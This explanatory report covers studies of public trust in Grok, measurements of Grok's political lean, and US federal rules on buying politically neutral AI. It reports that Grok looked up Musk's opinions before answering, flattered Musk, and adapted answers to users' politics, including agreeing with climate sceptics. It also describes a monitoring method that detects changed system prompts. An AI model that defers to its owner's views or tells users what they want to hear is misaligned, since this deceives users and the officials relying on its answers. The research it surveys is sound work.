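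Participants first chose between pairs of statements on six economic topics. One statement in each pair matched the consensus among academic economists, and the other was a common misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. In the initial pool, 93% held at least one misconception with at least moderate conviction. Each participant then discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT over three rounds and rated their belief again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

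Before the conversation, a random draw decided what each person read:

- a blank waiting screen
- a general caution that AI systems can have biases, which developers try to reduce
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the person opposed
- a similar warning with details of Altman's politics and a photograph of him with a politician from that party

The researchers could truthfully describe Altman as a friend of either party. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump at the White House.

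| What participants read | Average fall in belief in the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of persuasion compared with blank screen |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| General caution | Almost the same | None detected |
| Training data biased against their party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9% to 35%) |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%) |

ChatGPT moved people who had seen a blank screen an average of 1.20 points away from the misconception. It moved those who had read about Altman 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share of participants who changed their minds completely also fell, from 34.4% to 22.1%. ChatGPT still persuaded people in every group. The general caution made almost no difference, which suggests that mentioning bias wasn't enough and the warning had to say that the bias was against people's own side.

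The important comparison for an owner effect is between the two partisan warnings. Adding Altman reduced persuasion by another 0.07 of a point, which is smaller than the standard error of the difference (about 0.085) and could easily be chance. The wording also differed, because the milder warning said slanted data "may cause" slanted answers and the stronger one dropped the "may". Even if the gap were real, the firmer wording could explain it. The experiment is good evidence that a claim of hostile political bias weakens a chatbot's influence, but almost no evidence that the chief executive's politics add to that effect.

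Altman may have been too obscure to have much effect, given how many Americans have no opinion of him. Musk's name might have a larger effect, or a smaller one because most people already know about his politics. The two-sided approach used with Altman would also not be believable with Musk. In January, only 4% of YouGov's respondents picked "left-wing" to describe him, while 32% picked "right-wing".

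DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined the conversations to see why persuasion had fallen. They had another model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more, then combined thousands of these judgements into a score for each participant. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they had stopped paying attention. Democrats and Republicans reacted to a similar degree. Arguing with a chatbot that might be slanted could be a good habit in an office, since an analyst who checks Grok's claims because of who owns it may catch errors that a trusting colleague would miss.

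After the conversation, the researchers also asked how far policymakers, such as members of Congress, should "use AI tools when seeking information on policy areas outside their expertise". Support was 0.24 standard deviations lower (95% interval 0.13 to 0.35) among people who had read the warning that mentioned Altman. That effect is modest, but large for a short text about a single chatbot, since the question was about AI tools in general. Their trust in chatbots to provide reliable information fell by less, 0.10 standard deviations. Some people apparently became warier of politicians relying on AI than of using it themselves.

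Support for politicians looking things up with a chatbot is very different from approval of a government contract. An official might distrust a chatbot on tax policy but be happy to have it summarise maintenance logs. The participants bought nothing, and each had one short conversation with a chatbot from a company that most of them knew little about.

### Politics may affect choice more than use

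In another pair of experiments, a chatbot's apparent politics mattered much less. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One searched left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other did the same for the right. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again.

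In one experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. When a chatbot confirmed a true headline, their trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 of a point, and when it rejected a false one, their trust fell by 0.78. They followed a chatbot that seemed politically distant almost as readily as one that seemed closer to their own views. The difference was negligible for true headlines overall and absent for false ones. It was clearest when the politically distant chatbot confirmed a true headline that was unwelcome to the participant's side.

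The contrast with the ChatGPT study probably has to do with what participants knew beforehand. He and colleagues told them only which news outlets each chatbot used, and the interface marked sources in blue or red. Nobody warned them that the chatbot was working against their side. Each answer also came with links and, where possible, a ruling from an established fact-checking site, so participants could judge more than the chatbot's leanings. It is also easier to accept a correction about a headline than about a long-held belief on rent control.

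Politics had a much stronger effect when people could choose a chatbot. In the other experiment, where 293 participants picked one chatbot for all eight headlines, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. He and colleagues also cite preliminary research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand suggesting that Republicans on X tend to ask Grok rather than Perplexity for fact-checks. People seem to pick a chatbot partly by its politics and then believe much the same things whichever one they use.

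If that pattern carries over to government, people's views of Musk would mainly affect which AI an agency buys, or whether a soldier on GenAI.mil opens Grok, Gemini or ChatGPT. The effect would be harder to detect among people already using Grok. This would fit the reports of low use at some agencies, though low use could have other causes.

Disliking a chatbot's politics also does little to stop people from believing its mistakes. When the chatbots wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by 0.96 of a point, about as much as it rose after a correct answer. An employee who strongly dislikes Musk but has to use Grok at work may still believe its mistakes.

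### How people judge Grok's answers without its name

Measuring the effect of Musk's name requires knowing how people rate Grok when they don't know it is Grok. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked people whether chatbots' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. According to the summary in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), users saw a leftward slant across a range of models and preferred more neutral answers.

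*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares Americans' approval of answers from five companies' AI models. The researchers took 200 questions on 20 contested issues from Reddit posts and collected the models' answers. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their own position on four of the issues and rated an answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, and averaged the scores separately for people on the liberal and conservative sides of each issue.

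| Model | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok (xAI) | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Grok was the only one of the five models that liberals and conservatives liked about equally, and a supporter could fairly call that balance. But the ratings were even because liberals liked Grok less than the other models. Conservatives rated its answers no higher than GPT's and slightly lower than Claude's. The average also hides differences between issues. For instance, liberals liked Grok's answers on abortion more than conservatives did, and the reverse was true for deportation. The next section covers the separate question of whether an answer leans in some objective sense.

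These blind ratings are a useful baseline. If Republicans prefer Grok when they can see its name, the content of its political answers doesn't seem to be the reason. The reason might be Musk, Grok's place inside X, or its reputation for being "anti-woke". If Democrats rejected Grok by a wide margin once they saw the label, the blind results could explain only a small part of that rejection. Stray and colleagues tested one version, Grok 4.1 in its non-reasoning form, on policy questions, so an agency that wants help with code or contracts would learn little from the scores.

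### Tesla

Tesla, the electric car company Musk runs, offers a comparison from a consumer market. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), Kenneth Gillingham and three other Yale economists used county-level vehicle registrations to estimate how his political activity affected demand. Without it, they estimated, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, or about 1 million to 1.26 million more. Sales of other companies' electric and hybrid cars rose as some buyers switched.

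That is a very large owner effect, and it was measured in purchases rather than opinions. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the economists separated Musk's politics from other changes affecting Tesla over those years, including new competitors. The direction is plausible because electric car buyers before 2022 were more likely to be Democrats.

People's views of Musk should affect government purchases of Grok less than they affect Tesla sales. A Tesla buyer spends tens of thousands of dollars of their own money on a car that the neighbours can see. A contracting officer spends public money under rules, has a boss who may want Grok approved, and is unlikely to be asked about the choice socially. The officer may also have few substitutes, while a driver can choose from dozens of other cars.

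Individual employees are more like car buyers, because they are free to ignore Grok on GenAI.mil and don't have to justify it. Public opinion could also affect officials indirectly, through members of Congress or agency heads who worry about how a purchase looks. But for most of 2025 and 2026, the officials in charge answered to an administration that wanted Grok, so any political pressure on them would have been both for and against it.

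### An experiment that would isolate an owner effect

A suitable experiment would describe the same government tool to everyone and vary only two facts about it. Participants might read that an agency plans to give its staff a chatbot for summarising documents, and all would see the same price, security approval and sample of its work. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that Musk controls the developer, while the rest would see no owner named. A separate random draw would decide whether they read about a clean safety record or an incident like the antisemitic posts of July 2025. Everyone would then say whether the agency should buy the tool and whether they would use it themselves.

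This produces four groups. Suppose that with a clean record, 60% approve when no owner is named and 50% when Musk is named, and that with a bad record, the figures are 40% and 20%. Naming Musk lowers approval by 10 points when the record is clean and 20 when it is bad, an average of 15. A bad record lowers approval by 20 points when no owner is named and 30 when Musk is named, an average of 25. In this invented example, the record matters more than the owner, but people also judge the same failure more harshly when the company is Musk's. No existing poll could separate these effects.

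The researchers would have to commit in advance to analysing Democrats and Republicans separately. If Musk's name lowered approval by 15 points among Democrats and raised it by 15 among Republicans, the average effect could be close to zero, which could be misread as showing that his name made no difference. Several weeks before the experiment, they should also ask participants what they think of Musk. Asking in the same session would repeat Slingshot's mistake of making everyone think about him.

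A third version should name another unpopular executive. Zuckerberg would be a good choice because his ratings in Tech Oversight's poll, 34% favourable and 49% unfavourable, were close to Musk's in YouGov's. If naming Zuckerberg reduced acceptance as much as naming Musk, people would be reacting to technology billionaires in general. Altman would be a poor choice because many people have no view of him.

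The study would need roughly 800 participants from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point owner effect within each party, assuming about half of people approve to begin with and using the usual 5% significance level. The version with Zuckerberg would need more. Testing whether Musk's name makes a bad record 10 points more damaging would take about four times as many participants as testing for the owner effect alone.

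Keeping the study honest is harder, because the researchers can't tell people that Musk owns a product he doesn't own, or invent a scandal for a real one. They could ask participants to imagine a tool, but then the decisions would be hypothetical too. Or they could describe Grok for Government accurately without naming it and vary which true facts they mention. But anyone who read about a chatbot praising Hitler would probably guess that it was Musk's, even in the group that wasn't supposed to know. Asking all participants at the end who they thought had made the tool would at least show how often this happened.

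The participants should include federal employees, because we can't learn how a contracting officer behaves from a sample of the general public. The Pentagon could run an even better test on its own portal by sending routine questions to the same model, showing some staff the name "Grok" and others a neutral label, and recording who kept using it. This would take only a few weeks and would measure what employees do instead of what they tell a pollster. The administration has little reason to want the results, though, because it has called xAI a national champion.

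## Is Grok politically biased, and does it follow its owner's views?

A chatbot is politically biased if its answers consistently favour one party or ideology, measured against a stated standard. Perceived bias is poor evidence of this, since people may distrust a chatbot because of its owner even when its answers are balanced. By most of the standards researchers have tried, recent public versions of Grok are to the right of other leading chatbots, most of which lean left. How far Grok is from the centre is less clear, because researchers put the centre in different places. There is good evidence that Grok followed Musk's views in a few episodes in 2025, but nobody has shown that it generally does so.

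### How researchers measure a chatbot's politics

The simplest method is a questionnaire. In *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI, gave Grok 4 and its rivals 2,500 statements, such as "Wealthy individuals should pay significantly higher taxes". The models had to agree or disagree with each in one sentence. Tests like this cost little to run and are easy to repeat. But few people talk to a chatbot that way, and the format prevents models that would normally set out both sides from doing so. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

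In a paired-prompt test, a tester asks a model for the same piece of work from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against stricter gun laws, and compares the results. Anthropic uses this method on Claude and its competitors. The test can show that a model writes a much stronger essay for one side, but it can also give a good score to a model that helps equally with a true claim and a false one. Scores also depend on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 graded some pairs differently, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation.

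In a role-play test, the model acts as a character in a developing political dispute. Khetan and Khetan (2026) wrote 20 such stories for *PoliticsBench*, each in four stages. At each stage, the model describes its thoughts and chooses what to do. In one story, the police install AI cameras to stop muggings, a privacy group asks the character to sue, crime falls, and the system then falsely flags the character as a suspect. Role-play draws opinions out of models that avoid answering direct questions, but some of those opinions may be the character's rather than the model's. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two.

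Researchers can also ask people whether answers seem slanted, as Westwood and colleagues did with more than 10,000 Americans. Public reactions matter for a public service, but by this measure an accurate answer that annoys one party counts as biased.

Paying people to read thousands of long texts is expensive, so many researchers now use other models as raters. These models have their own political leanings, and some are far stricter raters than others.

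Any measure of political bias requires someone to decide what a neutral answer would be. The midpoint between the parties is a reasonable choice for abortion but a bad one for whether humans are warming the climate, because the midpoint would be wrong.

### How Grok moved to the right

Early versions of Grok leaned left. In December 2023, the researcher David Rozado gave Grok the Political Compass, a questionnaire with economic and social scales. Grok's answers were left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT's. Musk promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

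In September 2025, The New York Times published an analysis of how far xAI had shifted Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the connection software developers use. With the questions, they included system prompts xAI had used on different dates. This comes close to isolating the effect of the system prompts, because they changed while the questions stayed the same.

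With the prompt of 11 July 2025, Grok's answers were further right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the answers on social issues had moved left. Either way, xAI's instructions did not shift Grok's answers in the same direction on every topic, probably because a line about distrusting the media affects some subjects more than others.

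One change to Grok's prompt made it less accurate as well as more conservative. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok would not answer without "neutral statistics" with the May prompt. With the July prompt, it answered that the left had been. In June it had answered that the right was more violent, which the evidence supported, and Musk had complained about that answer.

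Users noticed the shift at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A single reply is weak evidence because a chatbot can answer the same question differently an hour later, but this one fits the pattern the newspaper found.

### Four models rate Grokipedia

Grok also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Musk promoted it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he has called "Wokepedia". Grokipedia is useful to researchers because they can compare its articles with Wikipedia's on the same subjects, whereas a chatbot's answers vary from one conversation to the next.

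*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles about people from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Four models (Claude, Grok, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France) rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in their favour). The instructions defined a neutral article as one that, among other things, covers all significant viewpoints fairly and avoids judgemental language.

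| Model acting as judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

The judges differed so much in strictness that no single percentage reliably measures how biased either encyclopedia is. However, all four rated Grokipedia neutral less often than Wikipedia. Hostility to xAI is a poor explanation for this result, because xAI's own model, Grok, was one of the four, although its gap was the smallest.

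A fairer objection is that Vlahos and colleagues adapted their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. They did not compare the ratings with those of human readers, so all four models could have made the same errors.

Vlahos and colleagues used experts' ratings of each politician's party to find out which politicians benefited. Politicians' Grokipedia ratings were about 0.22 points more favourable for every standard deviation (a common unit of spread) that their party stood further right on economics. Economic position made no detectable difference on Wikipedia. Politicians from parties that favoured LGBT equality did slightly worse on Grokipedia, by 0.10 points, and better on Wikipedia, by 0.08.

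These effects are modest on a scale from −2 to +2. Only 75 of the politicians were American, so the results cover politics around the world. A US agency would learn more from a study of Democrats and Republicans.

### Is it party, ideology or Musk?

Koch and Posztos (2026) made that comparison in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* to find out whether Grokipedia favours a party, exaggerates everyone's ideology, or helps the politicians Musk supports. They scored the biographies of 1,162 Democrats and Republicans on both encyclopedias in February 2026, then repeated the exercise with 1,614 in November.

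Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of Mike DeWine, Ohio's Republican governor, show how the scoring works. In April 2019 DeWine signed a law that banned abortion once a doctor could detect a fetal heartbeat. Wikipedia reports this plainly, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos ran both sentences through a program that estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives. It gave 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

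For every sentence in a biography, the program estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. Koch and Posztos average each set of probabilities and subtract the liberal average from the conservative one to get the biography's "lean". DeWine's lean is 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a rightward shift of 0.126, which matches the average shift for Republicans. If every sentence scored either zero or one, a shift of that size would mean that about one more sentence in eight read as if a conservative had written it.

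The DeWine example also shows a weakness in the method. He is a longstanding opponent of abortion, so the extra words could be useful background rather than praise. Koch and Posztos accept that their program can't distinguish between taking a side and describing one, though they think the DeWine sentence takes a side.

At first sight the results look like favouritism toward Republicans. In February, 89% of Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The figure for Democrats was 53%, and their average shift was almost zero. But that average hides movement in both directions. Koch and Posztos compared the November shifts with a standard measure of how members of Congress vote, which runs roughly from −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. They found that:

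shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A Republican with a voting score of 0.5 would therefore move right by about 0.18, and a Democrat at −0.5 would move left by about 0.05. A Democrat at −0.3 would hardly move, and one closer to the middle would move right. Grokipedia's lean rises about twice as steeply with ideology as Wikipedia's, and the ratio is similar within each party. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party.

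That conclusion explains why politicians within the same party get different treatment, but it doesn't explain all of the tilt. In the example above, the Republican and the Democrat are equally far from zero, but the Republican moves more than three times as far because the constant of 0.067 pushes everyone to the right. The constant might not mean much if zero on the voting scale isn't the true political centre. Earlier research that Vlahos and colleagues cite also found Wikipedia somewhat more negative about right-of-centre public figures, so some of Grokipedia's shift could be a correction.

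To test for Musk's influence, Koch and Posztos looked at races where America PAC, his political spending group, spent at least $100,000 in 2024 or 2026. The 27 Republicans in those races had an average shift of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.039 to 0.072). With so few politicians, the test could miss slight favouritism towards the first group, but the result makes strong favouritism unlikely. The test can't show whether Grokipedia reflects Musk's opinions on subjects such as immigration or birth rates.

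Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They did not test another company's model, which might do the same. The worldwide ratings fit this idea only partly, because it implies warmer treatment of socially liberal politicians on Grokipedia, but their treatment was slightly cooler.

### Grok compared with other chatbots

Musk has shared research that placed Grok closer to the centre than its rivals, according to Platformer. Two studies offer some support for this. In blind ratings collected by Stray and colleagues, Grok was the only one of five models whose answers liberals and conservatives liked about equally. In PoliticsBench, it was the only one of eight models that did not lean left.

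PoliticsBench scores run from −100 (fully conservative) to +100 (fully liberal) and are averaged across three judge models, one of which was Grok itself. Khetan and Khetan also had the judges score a deliberately balanced answer. It averaged +15.5 instead of zero, so the last column below subtracts 15.5 from each score.

| Model | Average score | Distance from the balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +38.6 | 23.1 left |
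| DeepSeek | +37.3 | 21.8 left |
| GPT | +29.1 | 13.6 left |
| Gemini | +28.4 | 12.9 left |
| Qwen (two versions) | +26.1 and +25.7 | 10.6 and 10.2 left |
| Claude | +24.8 | 9.3 left |
| Grok 4.1 | −7.8 | 23.3 right |

Grok is the most centrist model in the table if a score of zero is neutral, and its difference from zero could be due to chance. If the balanced answer's score is neutral instead, Claude is closest to the centre, and Grok is about as far to the right as Llama is to the left. One balanced answer is not much to base a standard on, but it shows how easily the choice of neutral point can reverse the ranking.

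Grok's score also varied the most from story to story. It opposed raising the minimum wage to $25 in one story, and a carbon tax and a neighbourhood halfway house in others. Elsewhere in the paper, Khetan and Khetan give its overall score as −17.8 and −22.7. All three figures are conservative, so Grok's conservative lean is more certain than the size of that lean.

### Different answers for different users

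Most bias tests assume that a chatbot gives everyone the same answer. In July 2026, Timoneda used 7,500 scripted conversations to test whether Grok 4.3 and five rivals treat liberals and conservatives differently. In each, an imaginary user first revealed a political opinion through small talk, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and twice pressed for a direct answer. Two models scored the replies. A reply that laid out both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal.

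Grok refused to take a position on abortion 85% of the time. When it did take one, it agreed with strongly conservative users and gave strongly liberal users answers near the middle. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged about 0 for the conservatives and about 4 for the liberals. This pattern is based on only 122 answers.

GPT-5.5 leaned the opposite way and refused only 7% of the time. Its answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives, so it agreed with liberals and gave conservatives the middle position. Claude refused nearly everyone except strong conservatives, whom it answered 35% of the time.

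Grok stood out more on climate change, where answers can be compared with a scientific consensus. On a scale where 10 matches the consensus, it scored 9.6 when the user had revealed nothing. Its average fell to 6.8 with users who were strongly sceptical of climate science, while GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stayed above 9.8. In the two groups of sceptics, 22% and 31% of Grok's answers agreed outright with the sceptic. Grok's score also fell, to 8.4, with users who strongly accepted the science, so something about the longer conversation, separate from the user's politics, may have shifted its answers. Grok condemned Nazism every time, even when the user was a sympathiser.

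Grok was also the only model that carried a user's politics over to a new subject. When the user moved from abortion to whether people should have free access to guns, Grok's answers tended to match the politics it could infer from the earlier conversation. A test that asks each question in a fresh chat would not detect this.

Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February. When Grok 3 answered, it adapted to both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but gave strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7. A simple average would not show this change. If refusals count as 5, the midpoint, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so both look moderate.

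Timoneda can't say whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training, but it fits the way Musk markets Grok. Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Musk promoted Grok 4.20, released between the two tested versions, with the words "Grok 4.20 is BASED".

Vlahos and colleagues note that earlier findings about Grok conflict, with some placing it on the left and others on the right. "Grok" has referred to more than a dozen models since 2023, and a result from one is weak evidence about the next, which probably explains part of the conflict.

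### Does Grok defer to Musk?

Three episodes in 2025 suggested that Grok gave Musk special treatment. The earliest was a February instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing him or Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Grok briefly blocked such answers. If xAI was right to blame a rogue employee, the instruction is not evidence of an order from Musk.

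In July, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Simon Willison tested this by asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, Grok's visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and a comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

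Willison thought the behavior was probably unintended, and xAI gave a similar explanation. According to xAI, when Grok was asked what it "thought", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes the line, which told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

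The explanation is plausible but not very reassuring. Grok consulted its owner's views without needing a biased instruction, so a buyer who read the whole system prompt would have found nothing wrong. The remedy was also just an instruction, which works only while it stays in the prompt and the model follows it. Musk's opinion could still influence an answer through training, without any search for users to notice.

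The third episode came in November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, when Grok began to flatter Musk and ranked him as "the world's top human". Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated Grok into it. Some surely tried, but Grok also praised him excessively without manipulation, when people simply asked it to describe him or compare him with other famous figures.

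Musk has had a more lasting influence on Grok by complaining about its answers. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", one of his favourite causes, according to New England Public Media (2025). Grok's answer about political violence also reversed after he objected to it. These changes came from his staff rather than from any tendency in the model to follow his views, and employees can be expected to change a product when its owner is unhappy with it.

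Other evidence suggests that Grok does not always follow Musk's views. Although Musk had endorsed Alternative for Germany, the journalist Marina Adami found Grok 2's answers about Germany's 2025 election balanced. Columbia Journalism Review reports that most of the sources Grok cited were official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations. Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination also stayed on the left in July 2025, so Musk presumably could not set its politics at will.

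### Has anyone tested the government version?

Nobody seems to have published a test of political bias in Grok for Government. The studies above used Grokipedia, the public chatbot or models that any developer can pay to use. These may all differ from the government version in training, system prompt and sources.

In 2025, The New York Times also put its 41 questions to a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the instructions used on X. According to The Decoder, the answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If agencies get a similar version, they may not see most of the slant that people see on X.

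The 2026 studies give less reason for confidence. Timoneda and PoliticsBench also reached Grok through an API, which presumably left out the instructions xAI uses on X, and both still found it to the right of its rivals. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but some of the tilt may now come from training, where an agency can't remove it by editing the prompt. Outsiders can't easily check this, because xAI discloses nothing about how it acquires its training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*.

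GSA tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias before its 2025 deal, but it has not released scores. Later warnings from inside the government were mostly about security, though one may matter for politics. Futurism, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reported that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. If the government version adapts to its users as Grok 4.3 did, two analysts with different politics could ask it about the same policy and each have their own view confirmed.

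An agency could check this fairly cheaply by running Timoneda's conversations on its own version of Grok. It would have to repeat the test after each update, and xAI has released three models since Grok 4.3.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a method that could alert the agency when the chatbot's answers change between full tests. A monitor asks the chatbot the same questions many times, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and averages them. Later, it repeats the process. To check whether the gap between the two averages is larger than chance would produce, it repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers into random groups and measures the gaps between those. In an experiment with Grok 4's real system prompt, the method caught all 37 altered prompts and raised no false alarms on 13 unaltered ones. A person still has to read the answers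 to find out in which direction they changed.

An agency that wants such checks may have to run them itself or write them into the contract, because federal guidance lets vendors evaluate their own models for bias (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*).

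## What do federal buying rules require about political bias?

An executive order from July 2025 allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. But suppliers can meet most of the resulting requirements with paperwork, and no agency has to test a model for political bias before buying it. The requirements are weakest for classified military systems, including those that use Grok.

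### Executive Order 14319

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, 15 days after Grok's antisemitic posts. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples of biased AI. All are of a kind that conservatives had complained about, and none resembles Grok's posts. One model, apparently Google's Gemini, had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people.

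The order created two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

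That last exception narrows the neutrality requirement. Suppose xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to favour free-market arguments. Hiding the line would break the rule, but if xAI showed it to users, it could argue that it had complied, even though the answers would be just as slanted. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because a model can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it. An agency could still object that such a model was not a neutral tool, but it would be harder to prove that the developer had done anything wrong.

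Trump left the details to OMB, with instructions to allow for technical limitations and avoid "over-prescription". OMB had to let suppliers disclose ideological judgements through documents such as the system prompt or test results. It also had to make suitable exceptions for national security systems. Contracts had to make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency ended the contract for noncompliance after giving the supplier reasonable time to fix the problem.

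The order does not give anyone a right to sue the government for ignoring it. Public Citizen could write to OMB about Grok, as it did three times, but it could not ask a judge to enforce the order.

### What OMB told agencies to do

OMB director Russell Vought gave agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. Officials usually call the memorandum M-26-04. It restates both principles but drops the words "such as DEI", so the neutrality principle no longer singles out one ideology.

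The memo covers any language model an agency procures, whatever its intended use. It exempts models under a free open-source licence, although agencies should still check them before use. It also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. National security systems are exempt too, but OMB encourages agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable.

For everything else, an agency must ask the supplier for:

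- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises things like training, known risks and test scores
- user resources, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way to send feedback about outputs that break the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox

A supplier could provide all of these without having tested its model for political bias. The memo lists bias test results only among the further information that an agency may request, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that OMB was directing suppliers to measure and disclose political bias.

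An agency can ask for further information, including the system prompt, the content filters, the results of red-teaming for bias, and the scores and methods of any bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. An agency considering Grok might want to know whether the restrictions xAI introduced during the image scandal, while several governments were investigating the company, also apply to the version sold to agencies. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data.

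Agencies must include terms covering the principles in every solicitation or order for a language model issued after 11 December 2025. They should add the terms to older contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. The weaker rule for older contracts applies to the 42-cent Grok deal, which GSA had announced eleven weeks before that date. But an agency that has placed a new order for Grok since 11 December should have included the terms. Hickok criticised the weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

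Under what OMB calls a materiality requirement, the agency should state in the contract which requirements are material to the supplier's eligibility and payment. If the supplier breaks one and refuses to correct the problem, the agency has grounds to end the contract for default. The label may also worry suppliers because, under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about meeting a requirement that is material to payment can owe three times the government's losses.

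OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies and create a process for employees to report outputs that violate the principles. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the memo as in force until 11 December 2027, when it will expire unless OMB decides otherwise. The order itself has no expiry date.

### GSA's attempt to write the principles into contracts

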